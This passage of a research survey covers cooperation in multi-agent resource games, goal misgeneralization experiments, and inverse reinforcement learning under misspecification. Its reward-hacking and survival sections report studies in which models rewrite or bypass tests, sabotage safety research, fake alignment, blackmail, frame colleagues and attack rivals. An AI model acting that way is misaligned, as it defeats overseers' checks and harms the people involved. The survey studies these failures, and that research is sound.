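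The networks had the same beam in every orchard, and how often they used it depended on how plentiful the apples were. This counts against Loukides's claim in *Artificial intelligence* (2017) that the experiment tells us nothing because agents will shoot if their designers give them guns. Leibo said in an e-mail, reported in TechCentral's *When our robot overlords arrive, will they decide to kill us*, that whether agents learn to cooperate or compete depends strongly on their environment. Defence in Depth's *Opening salvo fired in coming war with machines* (2017), a military reading of the experiment, stressed that the agents acted for individual gain and not for the reasons that people cooperate or fight.

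### More players and shared rewards

Researchers still use Gathering. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2026) describes a version in which both apples and players return after 25 steps, and notes that fighting wastes time and lowers the players' total reward. In Harvest, another game with a beam, attacks instead help preserve the apples, even though no agent limits its own harvesting. Apples in Harvest grow back faster when more apples remain nearby, and a patch that players strip bare never recovers. According to *Gossip Agents* (2026), trained agents eventually learn to use the beam to keep rivals out, which leaves few enough harvesters for the apples to regrow.

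*SocialJax* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2025) provides nine such games, including three versions of Harvest, and trains agents at least 50 times faster than the previous standard software. A four-cell matrix can't represent games with more than two players, so the researchers use Schelling diagrams, which plot the average return of a cooperator and of a defector against the number of other players who cooperate. To draw each diagram, they mixed agents trained on a shared reward with agents trained on their own rewards and averaged the returns over 30 episodes.

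The diagrams show that the layout of a game affects how many defectors a group can withstand. In an open Harvest field, a single defector severely reduces everyone else's return, because it takes the last apple in each patch. If walls divide the apples between two rooms, it takes more than one defector to do this much damage, because a lone defector that has emptied one room must find its way into the other. In Clean Up, apples grow only while a nearby river is clean, and keeping it clean takes at least three cooperators. A group that goes from three cooperators to two can lose its harvest even if no other member changes its behavior.

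Guo and colleagues also trained agents that receive part of one another's rewards. At a sharing ratio of 0.25, for example, another player's point is worth a quarter as much to an agent as one of its own. The table gives the average returns.

| Game | No sharing | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | Full sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harvest, open field | 67 | 70 | 283 | 393 | 420 |
| Harvest, two rooms with one entrance each | 71 | 191 | 311 | 323 | 338 |
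| Harvest, two rooms with two entrances each | 69 | 136 | 292 | 328 | 342 |
| Clean Up | 0 | 1,260 | 1,780 | 1,310 | 970 |
| Gift Refinement | 105 | 184 | 299 | 342 | 505 |

In Gift Refinement (last row), players can give away tokens that become more valuable to whoever receives them. Returns in Clean Up rise from 0 to 1,260 with the first quarter of sharing, and returns in the open field rise from 70 to 283 with the second quarter. But sharing, unlike scarcity in Gathering, changes each agent's reward function, so the agents must learn a new objective. The sharing ratios tested are also too far apart to show whether returns jump at some ratio or climb steadily between two of them.

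In the three Harvest rows, the effect of the layout depends on the reward function. Without sharing, it makes almost no difference, because selfish agents exhaust the apples in all three. At a ratio of 0.25, agents in the open field still do badly, but those with two single-entrance rooms earn nearly three times as much.

### Language models under scarcity

Researchers now run similar tests on agents built from language models. Most of these models read the game's rules and choose their actions in words, without being trained on the game. Any change in their behaviour therefore comes from how an already trained model responds to a new situation.

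Hansen, Tonini and Torrielli (2026), in *The Energy Society*, gave five small models a stock of energy that they used up with every word they generated. The models earned energy by answering test questions, which served as jobs, and a model that ran out stopped until another donated some. The researchers told each model to maximize its own energy in the competitive version and the group's total in the cooperative version. Each setting had five runs of up to 30 rounds.

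Halving the number of jobs, from 12 to 6 per round, had mixed effects. In the competitive version, the three smallest models stayed active for all 30 rounds, as before. One of the two larger models lasted 9.2 rounds on average, down from 14.0, and the other lasted 7.2, up from 5.2. In the cooperative version, two of the small models became more efficient, partly because they chose more hard jobs and solved more of them. Hansen and colleagues cautiously suggest that the shorter list made good jobs easier to spot. The models also chose the same job as one another more often, which splits the reward. In the competitive version, these collisions rose from 12.8 to 17.2 per run.

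Changing the instructions had a clearer effect than scarcity. In the original setting, no model donated energy under the competitive instructions, while one spent 29 per cent of its actions donating under the cooperative ones. The researchers also let the models sabotage a job for 10 energy, and the models did so only four times across all runs. This is weak evidence about whether scarcity leads to attacks, because the sabotage test kept all 12 jobs. Sabotage also makes a job worthless to everyone, including the saboteur, whereas an attacker in Gathering gets the apples its rival would have taken.

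In a harsher test, reported in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) placed two agents side by side with little energy and none to find. The agents could share energy or kill each other to take it. The instructions described the world but set no goal. GPT-4o attacked in 83 per cent of trials and two Gemini models in 50 per cent. The other five models never attacked, and one of them, Claude 3.5 Haiku, shared its energy in 83 per cent of trials. When the prompt called the situation a game, GPT-4o's attack rate fell to 17 per cent. All the rates are multiples of one sixth, which suggests only about six trials per setting, so the figures are rough. Still, attack rates differed greatly between models and between prompt wordings at the same level of scarcity.

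Scarcity may also affect what agents tell one another. *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (2026) finds that, in a simulated market, the odds of a misleading or otherwise misaligned message were 1.58 times as high when the sender's stock was low. But the result depends on which models judged the messages. With labels based on three judges, the odds ratio was 1.10, and the data were consistent with no effect.

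*Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026) studies language models that share a fishery and can pass laws, fine members or expel them. When fish were abundant, self-government raised the whole group's chance of survival by 22.5 percentage points. When there were too few fish to feed everyone, this advantage disappeared. The agents proposed laws that would have saved the group, including laws to remove members, but voted those laws down.

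### Where sweeps find thresholds

In *Draining the Energy Commons*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) had four copies of a language model draw electricity from a shared reserve under different levels of scarcity. The reserve refills fastest when it is half full. The agents together need 11 kilowatt-hours per round, and the researchers set the maximum refill at 13.75, 11, 10 or 9.17. Models from all three companies tested kept the reserve at least half full on average at the two higher settings and overdrew it at the two lower ones.

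This clear threshold could come from the reserve itself. Agents that drew a fixed 11 kilowatt-hours every round would also keep the reserve stable at a refill of 11 and drain it at a refill of 10. At the lowest setting, requests over the first 12 rounds averaged 1.21 times the maximum refill, or about 11.1 kilowatt-hours, so the agents had hardly adjusted their demand to the shortage. The researchers calculated that a common policy of switching off some appliances would have preserved the reserve.

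In the same calculations, lowering the discount factor from 0.95 to 0.90 changes what self-interested agents should do. At 0.95, agents that each maximize their own service preserve the reserve at all four settings, but at 0.90 they deplete it at the two lowest. Patience therefore protects the shared resource in the energy game, where the delayed benefit comes from restraint, but it made attacks more common in Gathering, where the delayed benefit comes from shooting.

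Agents sometimes keep cooperating at the same level even when a change in risk changes which plan is best. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) studies a game in which six players start with 40 units each and can contribute to a shared pool over ten rounds. If the pool falls short of 120, everyone loses what they have left with probability $p$. Contributing nothing leaves each player with $40(1-p)$ on average, while contributing an equal share of the target leaves 20, so the group does better contributing nothing when $p$ is below 0.5 and contributing equal shares when it is above. The researchers tested five models at 11 levels of risk, with copies of the same model playing all six positions. Four of the five contributed about an equal share at every level above zero, and four also contributed when there was no risk. Several could identify the better plan at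 a given risk but still didn't change their contributions. When prompted that only its own cash mattered, one model, GPT-5.6 Luna, switched from contributing little at low risk to contributing an equal share at high risk.

Johnson (2026), in *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, finds that the type of population that does best changes when a resource's capacity crosses a threshold. Seven agents built on small language models repeatedly decided whether to use a resource that could serve between one and six of them. When it could serve fewer than about half, agents that learned from reward overloaded it more often than agents that chose at random, but when it could serve more than half, diverse agents that learned did better. Learning agents that could also sense one another formed groups, typically of three, three and one, and Johnson attributes this reversal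 to whether such groups fit within the capacity. The ranking of the populations can reverse without any agent's behaviour changing suddenly.

A more abrupt change appears among agents trained by Q-learning, the method behind the Gathering networks. *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm* (2026) describes a study in which a mix of these agents and players with fixed strategies competed for resources. The group used the resources best at one particular mixture, where the researchers found a discontinuous jump, which physicists call a first-order phase transition.

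Group size can also affect whether agents cooperate. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had language models write selfish and collective strategies for several dilemmas, and simulated users who copy whichever strategies earn more. In larger groups, selfish strategies took over and total welfare fell. One reason may be that, in one of the games, a player who contributes one unit gets back $2/n$ of a unit in a group of $n$, which is half a unit among four players but only about 0.03 among 64. The researchers ran the copying simulation only for these two sizes, so their results don't show whether selfish strategies take over at a particular size or spread gradually as groups grow.

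So far, most results on punishment compare having it with not having it. *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (2025) varies both the strength of punishment and the growth rate of a shared resource, and finds that each changes the effect of the other, but the agents in that test follow fixed rules and don't learn. *Avalon-M1* (2026) reports on a language model trained to earn rewards for a group and tested at several points in training on a game it had not trained on. Without punishment, the model contributed an average of 81 per cent of what it had to a common fund when tested at training step 100, but 31 per cent at step 150. When players could punish one another, contributions stayed between 94 and 97 per cent throughout. Tests during the first 100 steps would have given little warning of the drop, and tests that always allowed punishment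 would not have shown it.

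## How rare situations in training decide which goal is learned

The imagined foragers that learned to disable rivals in poor orchards, and kept doing so in a rich one, were an example of goal misgeneralization. Researchers have produced the same failure in real agents, and have varied how many training situations separate the intended goal from others to see what prevents it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) distinguishes goal misgeneralization from goal misspecification, in which a developer or user gives the system a poor stand-in for the intended goal.

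### Telling a wrong goal from a lost skill

When an agent earns little in a new environment, Langosco and colleagues decide whether it has a wrong goal or has lost its skill by comparing two explanations of its path $\tau$, the sequence of situations and actions it goes through. In one explanation, the path comes from an agent that pursues some reward function $R$. In the other, it comes from what they call a device, a fixed rule $d$ for acting that has no goal. Each explanation averages over many candidates, weighted by how plausible they were beforehand:

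$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) = \sum_R p(\tau \mid R)\,\eta(R), \qquad p_{\text{dev}}(\tau) = \sum_d p(\tau \mid d)\,\eta(d)$$

By their definition, a policy misgeneralizes its goal if it earns little reward in the new environment and $p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) > p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)$ on average over its paths. They tested the definition on a small grid where the goal had always been in the same square during training. When the goal moved and a policy still went straight to the old square, the calculated probability that the path came from an agent was over 99.9 per cent. The probability was 7 per cent for a policy that had memorized its moves and got stuck when it started elsewhere.

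The calculation quickly becomes intractable in larger environments, and Langosco and colleagues note that systems of several agents don't fit naturally into it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) uses a looser definition that applies to any learning system. Under this definition, a system misgeneralizes its goal if it can still achieve the intended goal in the new situation, perhaps after a little extra tuning, but its behaviour fits some other goal, whether or not it represents that other goal internally.

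### Coins, shields and bad guides

The first demonstrations, in 2022, used small networks trained on simple games. In CoinRun, a character starts at the left of an obstacle course and earns 10 points for reaching a coin, the only source of reward. Langosco and colleagues always put the coin at the right end during training. When they placed it at random after training, the agent still avoided the obstacles but generally ran past the coin to the end of the course. Placing the coin at random in 2 per cent of the training levels made this failure much rarer, and higher percentages reduced it further.

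The change was slower in a maze game where a mouse looks for cheese. Langosco and colleagues trained agents with the cheese in a region at the top right, and enlarged the region step by step from a single position to a size of 16. As the region grew, the agents got better at finding cheese elsewhere, but they kept using its usual location as a guide until the region was quite large. Varying the reward's position near its usual place had more effect in CoinRun. When Shah and colleagues repeated the CoinRun experiment, agents trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the course learned to find them anywhere.

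Shah and colleagues also built a game in which the length of training episodes decided the result. On a grid with five apples, five shields and five monsters, the agent gains a point for each apple and loses one whenever a monster catches it without a shield. A shield destroys the monster that runs into it and is used up. The best policy is to collect shields while monsters remain, then apples.

The researchers trained agents on episodes of 25, 100 or 200 steps and tested them all for 200 steps. Monsters are almost always present during the first 25 steps, so agents trained on the shortest episodes had little experience without monsters. In the longer test, these agents often destroyed every monster and then kept collecting shields. They still collected some apples, but fewer than they could have. Agents trained for 100 steps behaved almost exactly like those trained for 200. With only three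 lengths tested, we can't tell how abruptly the behaviour changes between 25 and 100 steps.

An agent's own lack of skill can keep a situation out of its training. In another of these games, an agent earns a point for each tree it chops down, and trees grow back faster when more are standing. A beginner chops so slowly that trees are rarely scarce, so for a long time getting better at chopping always earns it more reward. The agent eventually became good enough to clear nearly the whole forest, then earned almost nothing for a long period before it learned to leave some trees standing. If no new trees could grow once all were gone, the forest never recovered.

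The most strategic of these examples came from an agent that other researchers had built for a different purpose. It had to visit coloured spheres in an unknown order, and during training it sometimes had a partner that knew the order. Shah and colleagues kept the rules and reward function the same but replaced this partner with one that always chose a wrong sphere. The agent followed the new partner anyway and did far worse than an agent moving at random, although it could observe the penalties it was receiving.

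### How small a share is too small

Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove a theorem that partly answers how many distinguishing situations training must contain. They call each layout of a game a level. In a non-distinguishing level, every policy that is best for the proxy goal is also best for the true goal. In a distinguishing level, at least one policy that is best for the proxy goal falls more than some amount $C$ short of the best possible return on the true goal. Distinguishing levels make up a share $\alpha$ of training and a larger share $\beta$ of what the agent meets in use, and all other levels are non-distinguishing.

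Suppose that returns lie between 0 and 1, and consider a policy that pursues the proxy goal everywhere. It loses nothing in the non-distinguishing levels and at most 1 in each of the others, so its average return in training satisfies

$$V_{\text{train}}(\text{proxy}) \ge V_{\text{train}}(\text{best}) - \alpha.$$

Real training stops at a policy whose return is close to the highest possible, say within $\varepsilon$ of it. If $\alpha \le \varepsilon$, then by Theorem 1 some policy that pursues the proxy goal meets this standard in training but falls more than $\beta C$ short of the best possible return in use.

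For example, let $\alpha$ be 0.01, and suppose that in distinguishing levels the proxy policy earns nothing and the best policy earns 0.9. The proxy policy then loses 0.009 in training, so training that stops within 0.02 of the optimum may end with this policy. If 95 per cent of the levels in use are distinguishing, the same policy loses 0.855 there, 95 times as much. Its training loss exceeds 0.02 once the share of distinguishing levels in training passes about 2.2 per cent, so a designer who raises that share from 2 to 2.5 per cent rules the policy out.

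The theorem shows only that training may accept such a policy. It doesn't cover what the network learns most easily, which determines whether training finds this policy or the intended one. If no situation in training distinguishes the two goals, even perfect optimization can't ensure that the agent learns the intended one. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves that if two goals have the same best policies throughout training but differ substantially elsewhere, training may produce a capable agent that pursues the wrong one.

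### Thresholds in three maze games

Abdel Sadek and colleagues then trained networks on three maze games and varied the share of distinguishing levels from 0.001 to 10 per cent, with 0 and 100 per cent for comparison. Ordinary training draws levels at random from a fixed mix, and the last column of the table gives the approximate share at which it stopped producing the failure.

| Game | True goal | Proxy goal | Usual level | Distinguishing level | Share needed |
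|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the Corner | Reach the cheese | Reach the top left corner | Cheese in the corner | Cheese elsewhere | 10% |
| Keys and Chests | Open chests | Collect keys as well | 3 keys, 10 chests | 10 keys, 3 chests | 10% |
| Cheese on a Dish | Reach the cheese | Reach the dish | Cheese on the dish | Cheese and dish apart | 1% |

Below these shares, the agents still did well in the usual levels. The researchers also scored them on the proxy goal, which was never used for training, to check that they were pursuing it in the distinguishing levels and not simply failing. The agents scored highly on the proxy goal where they did badly on the true goal.

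In Keys and Chests, keys are scarce in one kind of level and chests are scarce in the other. Each chest takes one key to open, so collecting every key is nearly always worthwhile when keys are scarce. When keys are plentiful, the agent wastes time gathering more than it can use.

The number of distinguishing levels needed is surprisingly large. A training run in the first game lasted 200 million steps, divided into stretches of 128. When 1 per cent of levels had the cheese away from the corner, roughly 16,000 of these stretches took place in such levels, and agents still learned to go to the corner. Langosco and colleagues found that 2 per cent was enough in CoinRun, so a share that is safe in one game may not be safe in another.

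The threshold can also change within a single game. In Cheese on a Dish, the agent's input has several layers, each mapping one kind of object. The dish appeared in six identical layers and the cheese in only one, which made the dish easier to learn. When the dish also appeared in only one layer, ordinary training became fairly robust even at small shares. Longer training helped a little too. At a share of 0.1 per cent, agents gradually stopped misgeneralizing after 200 million steps, as we would expect if longer training reduces $\varepsilon$. At still lower shares, ordinary training did much worse than most methods that favour levels where the agent has high regret, even after 1.5 billion steps.

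These results don't establish that the learned goal switches suddenly at a threshold. The tested shares are plotted on a logarithmic scale, so a rise that looks steep can span several percentage points, and the curves average over several training runs. Maps of individual agents in Cheese in the Corner suggest a more gradual change. For each setting, the researchers tested one trained agent with the cheese in 122 different positions in the same maze. Agents trained with a higher share of distinguishing levels found the cheese in more of these positions, though some still missed it in a few areas. An agent can therefore have learned the intended goal in one part of a maze but not in another.

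### The same training with a different random seed

Agents can learn different goals even when the share of training levels that distinguish between those goals stays fixed. In another experiment by Langosco and colleagues, an agent learned to find a yellow line in a maze and then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89 per cent of the time, as if it had learned to value colour over shape.

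Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, found a partial explanation in how the agent saw the maze. The software shrank each image before it reached the agent, which made lines invisible about half the time and gems about a fifth of the time. The researchers therefore built a simpler maze with clearly visible objects in pure colours. They trained 100 agents to reach a yellow line, changing only the random seed, the number that determined each network's starting weights, the order of random events and the mazes used in training.

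Most of these agents strongly preferred the yellow gem to a red line, though several had no preference. Given the gem and a green line, many preferred the line, while others still preferred the gem. Nearly all of them could still reach objects quickly. A designer who trained only one agent could have concluded that such agents follow colour, or that they follow shape, depending on the seed.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek trace most of this to the way computers store images. Each image has a red, a green and a blue channel, and yellow is bright in both red and green. An agent can therefore learn to find a yellow line through either channel, and both work equally well in training. On a black background, however, a green line is invisible in the red channel. When the researchers offered agents a red line and a green line on a black background, the agents split roughly evenly, and many showed no strong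 preference. An agent's choice between these lines accounted for about 56 per cent of the variation in how often agents chose the yellow gem over the red line, so the channel explains much, but not all, of the apparent preference for colour or shape.

They also trained 512 agents to find a white line, again changing only the seed, and tested each on 11 pairs of objects. Only one agent both reached objects quickly and strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line. If one run in 512 produces an agent like this, a developer who trains 100 agents has about an 82 per cent chance of seeing none.

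### Goals, habits and shortcuts in perception

Given these findings, a sceptic could reasonably doubt that the agents have goals at all. An agent that heads for whatever is bright in the green channel may have learned a perceptual shortcut, and one that runs to the right may have learned a habit. Both would still meet the definition that Shah and colleagues use, which requires only that the behaviour fit some goal. The distinction matters more for the remedy, because giving the dish fewer layers or enlarging the image can fix a perceptual shortcut without any new levels.

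To test what their CoinRun agent had learned, Langosco and colleagues made the wall at the end of the course permeable. The agent reached the wall 114 times and ran through it every time. Yet the part of the network that estimates future reward gave its highest estimates just before the wall, and the presence of a coin made no noticeable difference to them. The part that chooses actions and the part that estimates reward had learned different proxies, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that a single goal stored inside the agent guides everything it does.

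Some cases reported as goal misgeneralization are better described as failures of skill. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) trains a policy in the form of a human-readable decision tree on a grid where the goal and a patch of lava never move. The agent solves that grid but gets stuck when either the goal or the lava is in a different place.

Brown and Young (2026) found stronger evidence of something like a goal in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*. They trained 108 agents to reach objects with particular shapes and colours, some with one target and others with two in sequence. They then offered each agent all 276 pairs from a set of 24 objects, and most pairs included objects the agent had never trained on. No ranking of the objects would have predicted erratic choices, but when Brown and Young scored each object using three quarters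 of the pairs, the scores correctly predicted which object the agent would choose more often in 89.73 per cent of the remaining pairs, where guessing would be right half the time.

This makes the agents' behaviour coherent, but it doesn't prove that they represent a goal, because a perceptual rule such as "approach whatever most resembles the target" would also rank objects consistently. Shape tended to matter more than colour in these agents, the reverse of what Langosco and colleagues observed. This is another reason not to treat either preference as a general rule.

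One proposed rule is that agents learn the simplest goal that succeeds in training. The forum post *Reinforcement Learning Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) argues that a simple goal constrains fewer of a network's parameters, so more parameter settings implement it and training is more likely to find one of them. For example, "go to the end of the level" is simpler than "pick up the coin and go to the end". The post presents this argument as an intuition and reports no experiment to test it. A commenter suggests that the order in which an agent learns things may matter more.

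Brown and Young's results support the comment. Agents trained on one target and then another still valued features of the first, even features that had no role in the second stage. When the two targets shared a feature, such as shape, agents valued the shared feature more and learned less about the new one. Reversing the order of the two stages could change the final preferences considerably. A designer who adds the missing situations late in training may therefore get a different result from one who includes them from the start, even if both use the same number of them.

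### One instruction in a language model's training

Language models now learn from reward on programming tasks, where they are rewarded if their answer passes automated tests. Some models learn to pass without solving the problem, for example by stopping the program before the tests run. This is called reward hacking, and it isn't itself goal misgeneralization because it begins with a faulty reward. But a model rewarded for cheating on tests could learn many lessons from it. It might learn to cheat on tests of that kind, or that it is the sort of system that breaks rules whenever it benefits from doing so, since both lessons fit the training equally well.

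In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic found that models that learn to hack their training tasks can also learn to misbehave more broadly. They used programming tasks from the company's own model training, and told the models about possible hacks either in the instructions or through extra training documents. According to *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026), models that learned to hack also sabotaged safety research, reasoned about harmful goals and pretended to share their developers' aims. When the training instructions described hacking as acceptable, a technique called inoculation prompting, the models still hacked but didn't develop the wider misconduct.

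Jose and Stastny reproduced both effects in Llama-3.3-70B, an open-weight model. They gave it 103 programming problems with deliberately incorrect tests, so honest solutions failed, and mentioned the available hacks in its instructions. In some runs, they also told it that its only goal was to pass the tests and that reward hacking counted as aligned behaviour in this setting. They then scored each model on ten measures of misconduct. In one scenario, the model learns of plans for a system to monitor it and has information it could use for blackmail. In another, an AI trading assistant can gain influence by framing a human colleague.

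Models that learned to hack without the added instruction scored between 0.25 and 0.36 overall. Models trained with the instruction scored about as low as those that never learned to hack. Each setting had five training runs, so the difference isn't just due to one lucky seed, but all the runs started from the same model.

The timing of the message mattered. Jose and Stastny also tried to teach the model beforehand that hacking is acceptable, by training it on about 56,000 invented articles and other documents. The model then spoke well of hacking, even in a debate, and approved more of its own hacks. Yet when it learned to hack without the instruction, it scored between 0.37 and 0.55 for misconduct, worse than models that had never seen the documents. A model's stated opinion of a behaviour is therefore a poor guide to what it will learn when rewarded for it. Jose and Stastny think the documents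 may have strengthened an existing association between hacking and misconduct that they were meant to break. Similar documents did create a new association, between hacking and particular ethical views.

Misconduct spreads less reliably in other models. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) repeated Anthropic's experiment with four open models at the UK AI Security Institute. All four learned to hack when the instructions described the hacks, but even the most misaligned of these runs had overall misconduct rates of only about 4 to 6 per cent. When the models knew of the hacks only from documents, two of the four learned to use them. One of these two, Olmo 7B, framed the colleague in 65 per cent of trials with one random seed and 39 per cent with another.

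According to Jose and Stastny, this study found no measurable benefit from the instruction. A commenter below the report by Golechha and colleagues agrees that the low rates and wide error bars make it hard to conclude much about this part. The instruction had little misconduct to prevent, so the result is only weak evidence against Jose and Stastny's finding.

### Behaviour tied to the training context

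A model trained with an instruction of this kind may still learn the behaviour, but show it mainly when the instruction is present. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), two small Qwen models trained on arithmetic tasks in which they could rewrite the test that checked their answers. When the training prompt included a sentence about passing the test, they exploited this loophole nearly 100 per cent of the time. Once the researchers removed the sentence, the models almost stopped doing so.

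In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) show that the attachment can be looser than this. They trained models on examples of bad behaviour, such as obvious lies, with an instruction that made the behaviour acceptable. The models then gave harmless answers to ordinary questions. But the original instruction could trigger misconduct beyond anything in the examples, and so could innocent instructions with a similar form, even ones that meant the opposite. The problem shrank but didn't disappear when models trained on their own outputs or on examples that included reasoning, as is likely in reward-based training at AI companies.

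Diluting bad examples with good ones had a similar effect. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on mixtures of ordinary helpful conversations and code with hidden security flaws. They then asked the models questions unrelated to code, with and without an instruction to format the answer like code. The table gives the share of misaligned answers.

| Flawed code in training | Format of the question | GPT-4o | GPT-4.1 |
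|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 90% | Ordinary | below 0.4% | below 2.1% |
| 20% | Answer as code | 22.3% | 31.2% |
| 90% | Answer as code | 25.0% | 43.3% |

For GPT-4o, most of the increase came as the share of flawed code in the training data rose to 20 per cent. Models trained on data with only 5 per cent flawed code still gave some misaligned answers in the code format. A developer who tested the models only with ordinary questions would have seen almost nothing wrong at any of these shares.

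Smaller shares can matter when later training rewards the same behaviour. *Countdown-Code* reports that models learned reward hacking when 1 per cent of their initial training examples showed it, and that the hacking resurfaced when they went on to learn from reward. In Cheese in the Corner, placing the cheese elsewhere in 1 per cent of levels was not enough to teach the intended goal. The results probably differ because reward favoured hacking in every later task where it worked, whereas going to the corner still earned full reward in 99 per cent of the maze levels.

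In the experiment by Dubiński and colleagues, the average rate of misaligned answers across all questions rose steadily as the share of flawed code increased. On some individual questions, however, misaligned answers appeared abruptly once the share passed a certain point, and on others they were most common at an intermediate share. For one such question, about what the model would wish for, the researchers trained six models at each of three shares, and the differences between shares were too large to attribute to chance.

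## Reward functions that are themselves learned

The CoinRun agents ran past coins even though coins were still the only thing that earned them points, which anyone could confirm by reading the code. Reading the code helps less when the reward function is also learned. A program may have inferred the function from demonstrations, or selected it because agents trained on it did well. Either way, the function depends on the environment, so a small change there can give an agent a different reward function, which further training will reinforce.

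### Inferring a reward function from behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from a policy, which an observer usually estimates from demonstrations. The observer has to assume a behavioural model, which is a rule for how the agent turns rewards into actions, and then looks for a reward function that would produce the policy under that model. Two common assumptions are that the agent always acts optimally and that it follows the graded rule, applied to long-run returns.

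Usually many reward functions fit the same observed behavior. Skalse and Abate (2024) explain in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* that three kinds of change to a reward function leave the ranking of policies intact. The first multiplies every reward by the same positive number. The second, called potential shaping, changes when the agent receives reward. The agent gains something when it enters a situation and loses slightly more when it leaves, so that the two cancel after discounting. The third moves reward between the possible outcomes of an action while keeping the action's average reward the same.

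None of this matters to an observer who only wants to rank policies in that one environment. But whether a gain now cancels a loss later depends on the discount factor, and whether two outcomes average out depends on their probabilities. If the observer has the discount factor or the probabilities wrong, the inferred reward function can rank policies very differently from the true one.

### One detour on two maps

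Suppose a forager loses a tenth of a point per step and is walking along a straight path to a tree ten steps away. Halfway there, it steps off the path to the north, passes one square and steps back, which adds two steps. An observer assumes that the forager acts optimally and that the only other thing it might care about is a rival's camp.

On the observer's map, the camp is on the square that the forager walked around. The forager gave up 0.2 points to avoid the camp, so the penalty for passing through it must be at least 0.2. On a second map, the camp is one square north, on the detour. By that map, the forager gave up 0.2 points to visit the camp, so a visit must be worth at least 0.2. The maps differ only in where the camp is, but the same walk implies opposite preferences.

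Moving the camp is a large change for this particular decision, because it completely changes where the forager's steps lead. Skalse and Abate prove that much smaller errors can also be harmful. Let $\tau$ be the transition function, which gives the probability of each next situation after each action, and let $f_\tau$ be a behavioural model that uses it. Suppose an observer assumes model $f$ while the agent really follows model $g$. Skalse and Abate call $f$ $\epsilon$-robust to misspecification with $g$ if four conditions hold:

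- Any reward function that the observer could infer from the agent's policy is within a distance $\epsilon$ of the true one.
- The same would be true if the agent did follow $f$.
- $f$ can produce every policy that $g$ can.
- $f$ and $g$ are not the same model.

The distance between two reward functions is 0 if they rank all policies in the same order and 1 if they rank them in the opposite order. It is close to 0.5 for almost all pairs.

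Their Theorem 5 concerns models that give the same policy for any two reward functions with equal average rewards for every action under $\tau$. Both optimal behaviour and the graded rule meet this condition. Let $f_\tau$ be such a model, and suppose the observer assumes $f_{\tau_1}$ while the agent follows $f_{\tau_2}$, where the two transition functions differ. The observer's model is then not $\epsilon$-robust to this error for any $\epsilon$ below 0.5, whichever transition function and discount factor one uses to measure the distance between reward functions. An observer whose transition function is wrong by any amount therefore has no guarantee that the inferred reward function is closer to the truth than an unrelated one.

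Large rewards can cancel out on average, so a small error about the environment can mislead an observer about an agent's reward function. Suppose that a gap in a hedge leads past a camp with probability 0.50 and across an empty field otherwise, while a detour earns one point for certain. A forager that cares about neither place takes the detour. So does a forager that gains 500 points at the camp and loses 500 in the field, because the gap is worth zero to it on average. But if the gap led to the camp with probability 0.51, it would be worth ten points to this second forager. An observer who wrongly believes the probability is 0.51 and sees the second forager take the detour will therefore reject its true reward function.

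Theorem 4 gives the same result for an observer with the wrong discount factor, provided that actions affect what happens next. Suppose a route through the camp gives 99 points on arrival and takes away 100 a step later. With a discount factor of 0.99, the two cancel, since $99 - 0.99 \times 100 = 0$. With a discount factor of 0.95, they leave four points, enough to beat a direct route worth one. Published estimates of how fast people discount the future vary widely. In their longer article, Skalse and Abate also cite extensive evidence that people don't discount at a constant rate, although most inverse reinforcement learning assumes they do.

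Misjudging how randomly the agent acts does less harm. An observer who uses the graded rule with the wrong temperature still infers the correct ranking of policies.

### How worrying the theorems are

These are worst-case results, so one pair of badly matched reward functions is enough to rule out a guarantee. My hedge and camp examples rely on large rewards that nearly cancel, and these rewards must grow as the observer's error shrinks.

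If the two discount factors were 0.99 and 0.989, the camp would have to take back more than 1,000 points for the route through it to beat one worth a single point. Few designers would find such a reward function plausible. Skalse and Abate suggest that excluding some reward functions in advance could restore certain guarantees, as long as the true one is not excluded.

The experimental results are less discouraging than the theorems. According to Skalse and Abate, Chan and colleagues found in 2021 that a wrong behavioural model can cause large errors in the inferred reward, but that the errors shrink as the model improves. Demonstrations from several environments also help, because a reward function that explains the forager's route on one map may fail to explain its route on another.

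Errors in the observed behaviour can matter as much as errors in the map. Under the graded rule, a forager that gains a thousandth of a point at each camp behaves almost exactly like one that loses a thousandth, so slightly miscounting their visits can reverse the inferred preference. Skalse and Abate prove that every behavioural model in which the policy varies continuously with the reward has this weakness, even when only reward functions of a fixed overall size are considered. Conversely, a slightly different reward can reverse the best behaviour when the options are nearly tied.

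### Moving a reward function to a new environment

An inferred reward function can also fail when it is used in a new environment, even if the observer made no mistakes in the original one. Suppose the forager always turns left at a hedge because the apples are behind it and the gap is on the left. A reward of one point for turning left reproduces this behaviour perfectly. If the designer moves the gap to the right, an agent trained on that reward keeps turning left, while an agent rewarded for reaching apples learns to turn right.

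Fu and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, formally defined this problem. They call a reward function disentangled from a set of dynamics if it has the same optimal policy as the true reward function under all of them. To remove unwanted shaping, they let the learned reward depend only on the current situation, not on the action or what follows. This rules out the reward for turning left but allows the reward for being at the apples.

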